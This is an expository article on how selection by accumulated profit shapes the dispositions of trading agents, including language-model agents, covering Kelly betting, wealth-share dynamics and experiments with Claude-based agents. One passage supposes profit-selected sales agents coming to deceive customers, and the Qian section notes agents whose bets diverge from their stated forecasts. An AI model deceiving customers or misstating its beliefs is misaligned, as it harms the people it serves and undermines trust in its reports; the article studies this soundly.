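# Which Dispositions Survive When AI Agents Are Selected by Accumulated Profit

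## What it means to select agents by accumulated profit

Profit selection is any process by which agents with more accumulated profit gain weight in a market, outlast their rivals or leave more copies of themselves. Economists have used the idea since 1950 to explain why markets might look as if they were full of sensible firms and investors, even when few participants reason well. The idea now also applies to software, including language-model agents, which are programs in which a large language model chooses actions such as trades, bids or prices. Such an agent can hold an account, make or lose money in it, and serve as the template for the next agent its owner sets up.

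Two trading agents, A and B, start with $100 each and bet everything they have every round on whether it will rain. The pool pays all the money to the winning bets, in proportion to their size. A puts $70 on rain and $30 on dry weather, while B puts $50 on each. If it rains, the $120 bet on rain collects the whole $200 pool, or about $1.67 per dollar, which leaves A with $116.67 and B with $83.33. Neither agent has learned anything, but A now controls 58% of the money. If both bet in the same proportions again, the fraction of the pool on rain (in effect the market's price for rain) rises from 60% to nearly 62%, only because A has more to bet. *Asymptotically optimal strategies in a diffusion approximation of a repeated betting game* (Zhitlukhin, 2021) treats a pool of this kind as a small asset market. If hundreds of agents play for thousands of rounds, which dispositions will the agents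 that end up with the money have? A disposition here is a stable tendency in how an agent acts, such as betting its true beliefs, taking large risks, or misdescribing what it sells.

### Reinvestment, bankruptcy and copying

Profit can select agents in three ways, but the betting pool shows only reinvestment. Winners put their gains back into the market, so their trades carry more weight in the next round and the losers' trades carry less, even though nobody leaves. The economist Cootner described this effect in 1964, as Blume and Easley recount in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007). Traders who forecast consistently better than average would accumulate wealth, their forecasts would increasingly influence the price, and the price would move closer to the true value. This works only if agents keep what they earn, so an owner who resets every account to $100 each evening prevents it.

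Bankruptcy removes agents outright. Blume and Easley describe two ways it can happen to firms: a firm that relies on retained earnings can exhaust them, and a firm that relies on outside investors can fail when they refuse more capital or withdraw what they invested. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) simulates the first way with twenty language-model agents that answer arithmetic problems. Each agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one version of the market, a wrong answer incurs a fine of 500, so three wrong answers in a row take a new agent from 1,000 to 600, then 200, then below zero, which removes it from the market. In another version, errors carry no fine, but the agent pays one unit for every token (roughly, a word fragment) it writes. An agent that writes 310 tokens per answer,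 about the average at the start, goes bankrupt in its fifth round.

Owners also select agents by copying, running more agents like the ones that made money and dropping the rest. In the arithmetic market, the experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one based on a random pick from the five most profitable survivors. A language model rewrote the survivor's system prompt, the standing instructions that set an agent up, for the new agent. Every new agent started with 1,000 units regardless of its parent's earnings, so it inherited a version of the prompt but none of the wealth. In ordinary finance, strategies that are copied usually attract more capital too. Farmer and Geanakoplos (2008), in *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics*, compare a trading strategy to a species and the capital invested in it to the species' population. They add that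 profit is a large part of what makes a strategy spread, but that marketing and psychological appeal also matter. Where owners decide what to copy, appearing profitable gives an agent some of the advantages of being profitable.

Each mechanism selects on a different measure of profit. Reinvestment depends on an agent's return relative to the average, bankruptcy on whether its balance ever falls below the minimum, and copying on its rank when an owner checks. An agent can therefore do well on one measure and badly on another. A trader that takes huge risks may have the best average return and still go broke in its third round. A very cautious trader may never come near zero, yet no owner copies it and its share of the market's wealth keeps shrinking.

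### The arithmetic of wealth shares

Reinvestment has the simplest mathematics. An agent's wealth share is its wealth divided by the wealth of all agents in the market. Call its wealth at the end of a round, divided by its wealth at the start, its return. Then

new share = old share × own return ÷ average return,

where the average gives each agent a weight equal to its share. For agent A in the betting pool this is 0.5 × 1.167 ÷ 1, or 58%. The average there is exactly one because money only changes hands. In a market that grows, the average is above one, and an agent has to match it merely to stay where it is. Agents that can also spend or save complicate the rule a little: in *A Numerical Study on the Evolution of Portfolio Rules*, a trader's share rises if it reinvests a larger fraction of its wealth than the market does on average and also earns a better payoff than the average. Thrift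 matters alongside skill.

Small differences in growth rate take many rounds to noticeably change agents' shares of wealth. Suppose two agents start with equal wealth, and one grows by 2% a round while the other grows by 1%. After one round, the faster agent's share is 0.5 × 1.02 ÷ 1.015, or 50.2%. After 100 rounds, the faster agent's wealth has grown 7.24-fold and the slower agent's 2.70-fold, so the faster agent holds 7.24 ÷ (7.24 + 2.70), or about 73%, of the total. Its share reaches 95% by round 300 and exceeds 99% by round 500. The slower agent's share shrinks toward zero even though its wealth grows every round.

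Lo, Orr and Zhang (2018), in *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion*, give a general formula for two investors. If an agent starts with share $\lambda$ and its growth rate (the average change per round in the logarithm of its wealth) exceeds its rival's by $g$, then after $T$ rounds its share is

$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}e^{-gT}}.$$

In the example $g$ is about 0.00985 and $\lambda$ is one half, which gives the same 73%. The starting share matters a good deal in the short run. If the faster agent had started with 1% of the wealth, it would have needed about 466 rounds to catch up. In the long run only $g$ matters, which is why much of the theory concerns the Kelly rule, the betting or investment rule that maximises the growth rate of wealth.

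Biologists will recognise the pattern. Lo and colleagues point out that a wealth share corresponds closely to the frequency of a gene variant in a population, and that natural selection, too, works on reproduction relative to the population's average. Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, derives the link from the growth of capital. Let two types of trader, R and N, hold capital that grows at rates $\pi_R$ and $\pi_N$, and let $x$ be R's share of the total. Differentiating the share with respect to time gives

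$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)(\pi_R-\pi_N),$$

which is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory for two types. The left side is the speed at which R's share changes. The factor $x(1-x)$ is largest when the two types are equally common and close to zero when either is rare, so a new type with a real advantage spreads slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it mops up the last of its rivals.

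An agent vanishes if its wealth share tends to zero, survives if it does not, and dominates if its share tends to one. Zhitlukhin defines survival more precisely: with probability one, the upper limit of the share must stay positive as time goes to infinity. The share may therefore fall very low repeatedly, as long as it keeps recovering. *A Numerical Study on the Evolution of Portfolio Rules* uses a stricter definition, which requires the share to stay above some fixed positive level. An agent whose share dips to one part in a million before recovering can still survive under Zhitlukhin's definition, but a real agent with bills to pay would probably go bankrupt.

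A type of agent can survive without dominating, because growth rates can change. In Zhang's model, disciplined traders profit from the other traders' mistakes, so their advantage shrinks as they become more common. In one numerical case, their market share settles at 37.5% from any mixed starting point, and both types survive indefinitely.

### What selection needs

Selection requires variation, heredity and differential propagation, a list that Pilgrim and colleagues take from the biologist Lewontin. The agents must differ in how they act. Whatever makes them act that way must carry over from one round to the next, or from an agent to its copy. Some dispositions must also spread more than others because of how they perform. In the betting pool, heredity is trivial because A stays the same agent, and propagation is the growth of A's capital. This process can only shift capital among the dispositions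 present at the start. Copying agents with small changes adds variation, so it can lead a population to behaviour that no agent showed at first.

The variation can be very slight. All twenty agents in the arithmetic market ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in the wording of their prompts. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral version with no payments, in which they removed two agents at random each round and copied prompts from randomly chosen agents. That version keeps variation and heredity but removes differential propagation. It is a useful control because a language model asked to rewrite prompts may shift them in some direction even without selection, and that drift could otherwise be mistaken for selection.

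Some of these conditions already hold outside the laboratory. Zhang treats AI-based trading as already lowering the cost of processing information, monitoring markets and executing trades. Pilgrim and colleagues describe AI agents as increasingly embedded in economic activity, and expect them to compete with one another and with people for the same limited resources. But an AI system that trades or sells is under profit selection only if its gains stay in its account, its running costs come out of its own earnings, or its owner replaces losers with copies of winners. How far AI systems in general will evolve this way is disputed.

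### Selection, learning and stated incentives

Selection changes how many agents of each type there are, or how much money each type controls, without changing any individual agent. A population can also come to behave more profitably without selection, because its agents may learn from results or respond to a stated incentive. For example, a prompt that reads "maximise your profit or you will be shut down" can change what an agent does in the first round, before it has earned or lost anything. Zhang makes the same distinction when he separates the replicator equation from reinforcement learning, in which a single agent adjusts its behaviour in response to rewards.

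Selection can change an industry's average behaviour even if no firm adapts. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagines a survey after a rise in wages in which every businessman truthfully replies that he does not adjust his labour force. Firms that happen to employ less labour for each unit of capital now have lower costs than the rest, and more of them stay in business. The industry's average ratio of labour to capital therefore falls, an effect of wages that the survey answers would not reveal.

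The arithmetic market reproduces this situation by design. Pilgrim and colleagues never told the agents how the market paid or that they could go bankrupt, and gave them no feedback on their answers and no memory of earlier rounds. The agents could not learn, nor could they scheme to meet an incentive they knew nothing about, yet the populations under the two payment rules became very different. Pilgrim and colleagues contrast their design with an experiment by Ying and colleagues (2026), in which agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions after reflecting on how they did. This is learning because the change happens inside each agent, even though the agents compete and descriptions of such work often use the word "evolve".

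Real deployments will usually combine instructions to seek profit, memory of past experience, and selection by profit. A firm might tell its sales agents to earn as much as they can, let them keep notes on past customers, and shut down the least profitable ones every month. If those agents become dishonest, the remedy depends on the cause. Rewording the instructions may help if the agents were responding to them, but it does much less if the monthly shutdowns keep favouring the agents that profit most from deceiving customers.

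### Alchian, Friedman and the lucky survivors

Economists first turned to selection because they were uneasy with the standard assumption that firms maximise profit, which real managers could not do with poor information and an uncertain future. Alchian replied that firms did not need to maximise profit, because they survive if they realise positive profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever reasoning or motive lay behind the results. He also described the process in biological terms, comparing imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection. In his account, even clumsy imitation helps, since someone who copies a successful firm badly may find something better by accident.

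Friedman made a bolder claim than Alchian in 1953. In the passage that Blume and Easley quote, he argues that natural selection helps to validate the hypothesis that firms maximise profit, because the hypothesis sums up the conditions for survival. On this view, survivors act as if they had calculated how to maximise profit. Friedman often gets credit for the whole selection argument, which Blume and Easley elsewhere call a mistake, but the difference between the two economists' claims matters more than who came first. Alchian's survivors only have to beat the competitors they actually meet, as a runner can win a slow race in which nobody tries hard. Blume and Easley observe that profit maximisers can win only if some exist. The same limit applies to AI agents. If all the traders in a market are mediocre, selection will favour the least mediocre, so their success doesn't prove that they trade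 well.

Survival may not even prove that the surviving agents trade better than the others. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only people still moving are on that road, and an observer might call them far-sighted. He also borrows a calculation from the mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss falls back level with the other. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing. If players leave the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs are still playing after a thousand years. The number of unfinished games falls only with the square root of time, so after a hundred times as long, about a tenth as many remain. Alchian concludes that we can't infer skill from a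 firm's having lasted a century until we know how many firms started and what risks they ran.

Luck can also put the slower agent ahead in the example of the two agents that grow at 2% and 1%. Suppose that in each round chance adds a random amount to the gap between their growth rates, with a standard deviation of 0.1, about ten times the gap itself. The slower agent would be ahead roughly one time in six after 100 rounds, and about one time in a thousand after 1,000. An owner who picks agents to copy after a short trial will therefore often copy the wrong ones, and a longer trial makes this mistake less likely.

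In the 1960s, Fama and Cootner extended the argument from firms to investors. The resulting market selection hypothesis is that markets shift wealth to traders with more accurate beliefs until only those traders influence the market. *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) reports that the hypothesis holds in some economies and fails in others.

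## Why accurate forecasters gain wealth in betting markets

The betting pool is one economy where the market selection hypothesis holds, and a few lines of algebra prove it. Suppose each agent bets all its wealth every round, dividing it in proportion to the probabilities it assigns to the outcomes. An agent that gives rain a 60% chance puts 60% of its money on rain and 40% on dry weather. More accurate agents then gain wealth at the expense of less accurate ones, at an average rate that depends only on the difference in accuracy.

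### The odds cancel

Let $w_i$ be agent $i$'s share of the wealth, $b_i(s)$ the fraction of its money that it puts on outcome $s$, and $q(s)$ the price of $s$, which is the fraction of the whole pool on it. If $s$ happens, each dollar on $s$ collects $1/q(s)$ dollars, so the agent's new share is

$$w_i' = w_i\,\frac{b_i(s)}{q(s)}.$$

Dividing this by the same expression for a second agent, $j$, gives

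$$\frac{w_i'}{w_j'}=\frac{w_i}{w_j}\cdot\frac{b_i(s)}{b_j(s)}.$$

The price cancels out because both agents face the same odds. Agent $i$ therefore gains on $j$ only when it bet a larger fraction of its money on the outcome that occurred.

Over many rounds these ratios multiply, so it is easier to follow their logarithms, which add. If outcome $s$ has true probability $p(s)$, the logarithm of the wealth ratio changes each round by an average of

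$$\sum_s p(s)\ln\frac{b_i(s)}{b_j(s)} = D(p\,\|\,b_j)-D(p\,\|\,b_i),\qquad D(p\,\|\,b)=\sum_s p(s)\ln\frac{p(s)}{b(s)}.$$

$D$ is the relative entropy, which measures how far an agent's probabilities are from the true ones, in nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It is zero for a perfect forecaster and grows with the error. It is infinite for an agent that bets nothing on a possible outcome, because that agent loses everything the first time the outcome occurs.

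Suppose agent B from the earlier pool splits its money evenly, a new agent C puts 60% on rain, and the true chance of rain is 60%. Each rainy round multiplies C's wealth relative to B's by 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2, and each dry round multiplies it by 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. The logarithms of these factors are +0.1823 and −0.2231, so the log ratio grows by an average of 0.0201 nats per round. C's relative entropy is zero, so this growth comes entirely from B's error. If the two start with equal wealth, the expected log ratio after 100 rounds is 2.01. At that ratio, C has about 7.5 times as much money as B, or 88% of their combined total.

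C gets exactly that result if 60 of the 100 rounds are rainy. If 55 or fewer are rainy, which happens about 18% of the time, C finishes behind B.

The penalty for an error grows roughly with the square of the error, so wealth in a pool of this kind moves away from agents with large errors much faster than from those with small ones. B's forecast is off by ten percentage points. An agent that put 59% on rain would be off by one point, so C would gain on it by only 0.0002 nats a round and would need about 9,700 rounds to reach the same 88%.

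### Why bet in proportion to beliefs?

The rule that these agents follow comes from communication theory. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before the bookmakers hear them. The teams are evenly matched and the bets pay even money, but the wire is sometimes wrong. If the gambler stakes everything on each message, he maximises his average winnings and is certain to go broke eventually. Kelly had him stake a fixed fraction $\ell$ of his capital instead, so that each win multiplies it by $1+\ell$ and each loss by $1-\ell$. If the wire is right with probability $r$, his growth rate is

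$$r\ln(1+\ell)+(1-r)\ln(1-\ell),$$

which is highest when $\ell = 2r-1$. Blume (2011), in *Wealth Dynamics in Competitive Markets*, works through a case with a two-thirds chance of winning. The gambler should stake a third of his wealth each time, which gives a growth rate of 0.0566 a round, or about a 17-fold gain over 50 rounds with typical luck. Kelly's own interest was in the wire. He showed that when the odds are fair, the gambler's best growth rate equals the rate at which the wire transmits information.

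When the gambler can bet on every outcome and the house takes no cut, his growth rate is the sum of two terms, and the odds appear only in the one his bets don't affect. He therefore does best by betting in proportion to the probabilities and, as Kelly noted, ignoring the posted odds. This means putting some money on outcomes that look overpriced, but bets on opposite outcomes partly cancel, and the cancelled part works like cash. If the price of rain is 55%, C's 60–40 split has the same result as staking 11% of its wealth on rain and keeping 89% in cash. Its wealth rises by 9% if it rains and falls by 11% if it doesn't. Once the house takes a cut, bets that cancel each other lose money, so the gambler has to hold real cash instead and take the odds into account.

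The rule also depends on reinvestment. Kelly described a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but won't let him reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the outcome with the highest expected payoff, and in the long run he will earn more than anyone who divides the dollar differently. So an owner who empties each agent's account after every round, and later copies whichever agent earned the most in total, would favour a different way of betting from an owner who lets the money accumulate.

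Kelly compared his gambler only with others who divide their money in some fixed way. Breiman removed much of that restriction in 1961. He judged strategies by how many rounds they need to reach a large target fortune and by the size of the fortune after a set number of rounds. In the long run, the strategy that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth is essentially the only one that is best by both tests.

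Blume's lectures include a short proof that no rival's wealth can grow faster than a Kelly bettor's in the long run. Under any betting rule, the rival's wealth divided by the Kelly bettor's has an expected value of at most one. The probability that the rival is more than $n^2$ times as rich after $n$ rounds is therefore less than $1/n^2$. These probabilities have a finite sum over all rounds, so with probability one the rival gets that far ahead only finitely many times. After the last such round, the rival is at most $n^2$ times as rich, so its growth rate exceeds the Kelly bettor's by at most $(2\ln n)/n$ nats per round, which approaches zero as $n$ grows.

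Blume also shows that applying the Kelly rule to the wrong probabilities reduces an investor's growth by at most the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the investor's. In the betting pool, the loss is exactly that amount, so B falls behind C by 0.0201 nats a round.

### Wealth shares behave like probabilities

The formula for an agent's new share is also Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Suppose a statistician thinks the chance of rain is either 60% or 50% and considers the two theories equally likely. After one rainy day, she multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of rain under that theory, then divides by the average of the two chances. The probability of the 60% theory rises to 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.55, or 54.5%. If B and C start with equal wealth, C's share after one rainy round is also 54.5%, and the two calculations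 agree after every later round.

The price follows the same pattern. It equals the fraction of the pool bet on rain, which is the average of the agents' beliefs weighted by their wealth shares. It starts at 55% and rises to 55.5% after the rainy round, which would also be the statistician's forecast for the next day. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, derive both results for a market in which traders consume the same fraction of their wealth each period and invest the rest. They conclude that the market is a Bayesian learner, although no trader revises its beliefs.

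*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves the same for a prediction market, where agents buy and sell contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens. In the paper's simulation, 100 agents with equal starting wealth bet repeatedly on an event with a true probability of 0.5. Each agent held a fixed belief about that probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The price closely followed the frequency of the event so far. Early in one run, the event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, and the richest agents were those that believed the probability was about two thirds. This belief was well off the true value, but it fit the 15 outcomes best, and a Bayesian who had seen only those outcomes would also have favored it. Wealth can only reflect the outcomes so far, so after a few rounds the richest agents can be those whose mistaken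 beliefs happen to match a chance run of outcomes.

Their most general result needs no true probability at all. Score each forecast by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and add up the scores over all rounds. Let $L$ be the total for the market price and $L_i$ the total for agent $i$. Multiplying out the wealth formula round by round shows that agent $i$ ends with a share of $w_i e^{L-L_i}$, where $w_i$ is its starting share. No share can exceed one, so

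$$L \le L_i + \ln\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

The bound holds for every agent and every sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary. If 100 agents start with equal wealth, the price's total log loss exceeds the best agent's by at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, however long the market runs. Over 1,000 rounds, that is less than 0.005 nats a round.

### The best agent present can still be wrong

The bound compares the price only with the agents in the market, so a market of poor forecasters can satisfy it and still forecast poorly. Blume and Easley note that selection in this market cannot do better than the best-informed trader. If some agents hold correct beliefs, they end up with all the wealth and the price converges to the true probability. If none do, wealth goes to the agent whose beliefs have the smallest relative entropy with respect to the true probability, and the price converges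 to that agent's mistaken belief.

Selection for accurate forecasters can make the market price less accurate, as in the rain pool described earlier. Agent A put 70% on rain and B put 50%, and with equal wealth they set a price of 60%. Suppose the true chance of rain is also 60%, so the initial price is correct. Both agents are off by ten percentage points, but B's error is smaller when measured by relative entropy (0.0201 nats, against 0.0226 for A). In the long run B therefore takes all the wealth, as the theory predicts, and the price moves from 60% to 50%.

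Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, distinguish three ways a market can reach a good forecast. Different traders' errors can offset each other, wealth can shift to better-informed traders, or traders can learn from prices what others know. In the pool of A and B, the errors happen to offset each other at first, but the shift of wealth destroys that balance. An owner who wants an accurate price from a group of AI forecasters may therefore have reason to limit how much wealth any one of them can accumulate, at least when their errors tend to offset each other.

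A better forecaster's advantage can also take a very long time to show. B gains on A by only 0.0024 nats a round, while luck moves the log of their wealth ratio by about 0.4 in a single round. After 1,000 rounds, A would still be ahead about 43% of the time, often with almost all the money. B would lead in 98 of every 100 runs only after roughly 115,000 rounds.

### Right beliefs, wrong bets

*Evolution and Market Behavior* (Blume and Easley, 1992) drops the assumption, used so far, that every agent bets according to its beliefs. Traders may follow any rule for dividing their savings among assets. Each asset is a bet on a single outcome, and together the assets cover every outcome, which makes the market complete. When all traders save the same fraction of their wealth, the one that divides its savings according to the true probabilities has the highest expected growth in wealth share. If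 only one trader does so, it eventually holds all the wealth, and prices become what they would be if it were alone in the market. Traders with false beliefs can win if saving rates differ or the market is incomplete.

In this theorem, beliefs affect the outcome only through the bets they lead to. Blume and Easley compare a trading rule to a phenotype, an organism's observable traits, on which natural selection acts. If two traders hold the same correct beliefs but bet differently, one can gain wealth while the other loses it.

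Suppose that agents like B hold nearly all the wealth, so the price of rain stays close to 50%. C and D both know that the true chance is 60%. C puts 60% of its money on rain, while D aims for a higher average return and puts 80% on it. D's average return is 12% a round, and C's is 4%. But each rainy round multiplies D's wealth by 1.6 and each dry round multiplies it by 0.4, so the logarithm of its wealth falls by an average of 0.085 a round. After 100 rounds with typical luck, D's share of the wealth is about 1/4,700 of what it was. D loses to B despite knowing the true chance of rain, because B's bets are closer to the true probabilities than D's are.

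Economists would not call D irrational, because an 80–20 split can be the best available choice at that price for a trader who minds risk only a little. Blume and Easley reported in 1992 that irrational rules can drive out rational ones, even among traders with equal saving rates. The exception is a trader with logarithmic utility, for whom each doubling of wealth is equally valuable. Its preferences lead it to the Kelly rule, so accurate beliefs are enough to make it win.

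LeBaron (2007) found the same division in a simulated financial market. When all investors had logarithmic utility, wealth moved to those with the best forecasting methods. With other preferences, the market settled on methods that were far from the best in economic terms, so an investor's wealth was not a reliable sign of forecasting skill.

Caution slows the growth of wealth much less than D's boldness does. Many gamblers stake only a fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends, and Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this has the same effect as applying the full rule to a belief partway between the gambler's own and the market price. If C staked half the recommended amount at a price of 50%, it would bet as though rain had a 55% chance. It would still gain on B, but only about three quarters as fast as before.

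When all agents bet cautiously, the market price also changes. In a second simulation, each of 100 agents staked a fifth of the Kelly amount. After 150 rounds, the price was still volatile and gave extra weight to recent outcomes. Wealth also stayed more evenly spread than it would have been under Bayesian updating.

### A betting market of language models

Language models do not necessarily bet according to their beliefs, or even hold consistent ones. Qian (2026) tested the theory on instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*. Qian preregistered the test by publishing the predictions, the permitted margins of error and the rules for judging them before the runs they applied to. The second half of the study separately examines how groups of agents respond to incentives.

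The world in the betting half consists of three fair coin flips, so it has eight equally likely states. Three agents each receive some information about the flips, in one of four arrangements:

- each agent sees a different flip
- each agent sees a different pair of flips
- two agents see the same flip and the third sees another
- each agent sees a different flip through a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time

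For each possible signal, Qian asked twelve times for the probabilities of all eight states and averaged the answers. The information implied by an agent's forecasts is the relative entropy between each forecast and the starting probabilities, averaged over the signals the agent might receive. This should be ln 2, or 0.693 nats, for one flip seen clearly and 0.368 nats for one flip seen through the faulty sensor.

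Qian's main prediction, the gap law, is that the difference between two agents' growth rates equals the difference between the amounts of information they claim. The odds cancel when one growth rate is subtracted from the other, so the law holds as long as agents don't claim more or less than they know. An agent that trusted the faulty sensor completely would claim 0.693 nats and lose everything at the sensor's first mistake.

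The prediction held for all pairs of agents, with a largest deviation of 0.0457 nats against a permitted maximum of 0.05. That deviation came from the arrangement with pairs of flips, where one agent's slightly overcautious forecasts implied 1.301 nats of information when the signals carried 1.386. In the other three arrangements, the implied information matched the correct value to four decimal places.

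The close fit is less surprising than it looks because, as Qian notes, the gap law is an identity when every forecast is exactly right. The test therefore mostly measures whether the model can work out simple probabilities and report them honestly. Qian also calculated the growth rates in this part from the stated forecasts, without placing any bets, so an agent that states one probability and bets according to another would pass.

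The live market comes closer to real selection. Three agents observed the same flip through sensors with error rates of 0%, 10% and 25%. In each of 40 rounds, every agent saw its signal, its current wealth and the previous round's odds, then divided its money among the eight states. Qian ran this market five times with different random seeds. The agent with the perfect sensor finished with at least 99.9% of the wealth in every run. The other two finished in the predicted order in four runs and tied at zero in the fifth.

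The theory predicts a result this lopsided. The perfect sensor is worth 0.325 nats a round more than the next best, which adds up to 13 nats over 40 rounds, or a wealth ratio of more than 400,000 to one. But the outcome doesn't show that the agents followed the Kelly rule, because the agent with the perfect sensor would have won even faster if the two agents with faulty sensors had staked everything on their sensors' reports.

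Another failed prediction was that two agents that see the same flip would stay equal in wealth, since they should have the same beliefs and place the same bets. Qian required a gap of no more than 10% of their average share in at least four of five runs. Two runs ended exactly level, one ended with a split of 75% to 25%, and one with 37.5% to 62.5%. The fifth had no valid result because in one round nobody had bet on the state that came up, so the pool had no winner to pay.

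Qian attributes the gaps to random variation in the model's answers combined with all-in betting. The same prompt can produce different bets in the same round, and an agent that stakes everything on the wrong state is permanently out of the market. The final shares in the two unequal runs fit a milder version of this explanation, in which chance creates a gap without eliminating either agent, since both still had money. When two agents are equally accurate, the log ratio of their wealth has no average drift, so a gap created by chance tends to last.

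The run without a winner also suggests that the agents did not always bet their beliefs. Every signal in that market was accurate but covered only one flip, so it left four of the eight states equally likely, and the agents' stated forecasts reflected this. A Kelly bettor would have put a quarter of its money on each of those four states, including the true one. The pool had no winner, so every agent that still had money must have bet nothing on the true state. So models that can calculate the right probabilities may still bet like D, or more wildly.

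The experiment is tiny. All the evidence comes from one model, with three agents per market and eight possible states, and nobody paid the agents for accurate forecasts. The first attempt at the live market failed because most answers ran past the length limit before the agents gave their bets, and the software replaced the missing bets with even splits across all the states. Qian's preset checks detected the fault, and a rerun with a corrected format had no missing answers.

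Another test in the same study shows that a betting pool cannot reward agents for separate pieces of information that are useful only when combined. Qian gave one agent the result of an irrelevant coin flip and told another only whether the relevant flip had the same result. Neither signal was informative alone, and both agents gave even odds. A single instance that saw both signals worked out the answer and recovered about 90% of the available information. If the two agents each bet on their own signal, neither would gain wealth from the other, and the price would stay at 50% however many rounds they played.

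## When inaccurate traders survive

The agents in the betting pools put all their money back into the market every round. Most traders spend some of their money, and those that spend less have more left to bet. When agents choose how much to spend, an agent with false beliefs can sometimes outlast one that knows the true probabilities.

### Patience can make up for errors

Economists measure a trader's patience by its discount factor, $\beta$, which is the weight it gives to consumption next round relative to consumption now. A trader with logarithmic utility spends a fraction $1-\beta$ of its wealth each round and bets the rest in proportion to its beliefs. With a discount factor of 0.96, for example, it spends 4% and bets 96%. The formula for two agents' relative wealth therefore becomes

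$$\frac{w_i'}{w_j'}=\frac{w_i}{w_j}\cdot\frac{\beta_i\,b_i(s)}{\beta_j\,b_j(s)}.$$

The logarithm of this ratio grows by an average of $S_i-S_j$ a round, where

$$S_i=\ln\beta_i-D(p\,\|\,b_i).$$

Blume and Easley call $S_i$ the trader's survival index. It rises with patience and falls with forecasting error. In a complete market whose total wealth stays within fixed bounds, any trader whose index is below the market's highest vanishes.

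Agents B and C are again betting on rain, which has a true chance of 60%. C knows this, while B splits its bets evenly, an error of 0.0201 nats. This time B has a discount factor of 0.98 and C has one of 0.96. B's index is ln 0.98 − 0.0201, or −0.0403, which is higher than C's index of ln 0.96, or −0.0408. C therefore vanishes, and the price of rain settles at 50% even though C knew the true chance and was in the market from the start. To survive, C would need a discount factor of at least about 0.9605.

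The gap between the two indices is only 0.0005 nats a round, so it would be hard to distinguish from luck for a very long time. But when the odds are fairly even, a patient agent that saves one extra percentage point can make up for a forecast that is wrong by about seven percentage points.

If the two indices were equal, neither agent would vanish. Each would hold nearly all the wealth at some times and almost none at others, and the price would keep swinging between 50% and 60%. Blume and Easley find that with more than two traders and four or more possible outcomes, a trader can tie for the highest index and still vanish because its beliefs lie between those of the others. This may happen even to a trader whose beliefs are correct.

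### Why attitudes to risk drop out

The survival index has no term for attitude to risk, yet agent D lost wealth to B because it bet too boldly. That result assumed all agents save the same fraction of their wealth. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let agents choose their own saving and found that, among agents with the same discount factor, those with accurate predictions prosper most and drive out the rest. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that survival depends only on discount factors and beliefs in any Pareto-optimal allocation, where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Trade in a complete market always leads to such an allocation.

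Blume and Easley explain the result by looking at the distant future. B is certain that it will rain on half of all days in the long run, and C is certain that it will rain on 60% of them. Each gives zero probability to the futures that the other expects. B will therefore sell C all its consumption in futures where the rain settles at 60%, in exchange for C's consumption in futures where it settles at 50%. When the rain settles at 60%, B has nothing left. This trade doesn't depend on either agent's attitude to risk.

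The proof uses marginal utility, the value to a trader of one more unit of consumption. When all possible trades have taken place, the ratio of B's marginal utility to C's depends on their discount factors and on the probabilities they gave to the events so far. If the two are equally patient, the logarithm of this ratio grows by an average of 0.0201 a round, so the ratio tends to infinity. C's marginal utility can't fall to zero, because total consumption is bounded. B's must therefore rise without limit, which happens only if B's consumption falls to zero.

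B's attitude to risk still affects how fast it vanishes. In a common family of utility functions, a trader that consumes $c$ has marginal utility $c^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is its relative risk aversion. Logarithmic utility has a $\gamma$ of one, and more cautious traders have a higher $\gamma$. If C's consumption is roughly constant, B's shrinks by 0.0201/$\gamma$ nats a round, so B vanishes more slowly the more cautious it is.

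D, too, can survive when agents are free to choose how much they save. At a price of 50%, an agent that knows the true chance of rain puts 80% on it if its $\gamma$ is about 0.29. An agent this tolerant of risk is also keen to postpone spending when it expects good returns. Suppose agents like B hold nearly all the wealth, total consumption is constant, everyone has a discount factor of 0.8, and D expects prices to stay as they are. B then saves 80% of its wealth each round and D saves 93%. D's reckless betting still lowers its wealth growth by 0.085 nats a round, but its extra saving raises it by 0.153, so D gains on B.

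### Learners and imitators

Most traders update their beliefs as they gain experience. Blume and Easley's 2006 paper covers learners that start with a range of possible models and update them by Bayes' rule. Other things being equal, such learners do well if their range includes the true model. Among learners whose range includes it, those with fewer unknown parameters win.

*Market Selection in Large Economies* (Massari 2014) gives an example that adapts easily to the rain market. One agent assumes that each day's weather is independent of the day before, so it estimates only the chance of rain. Another allows for the weather to depend on the day before, so it estimates two chances of rain, one for the day after rain and one for the day after dry weather. If the days are independent, both agents' forecasts converge to the true chance of rain, but the second agent uses some of its evidence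 to learn that yesterday's weather doesn't matter.

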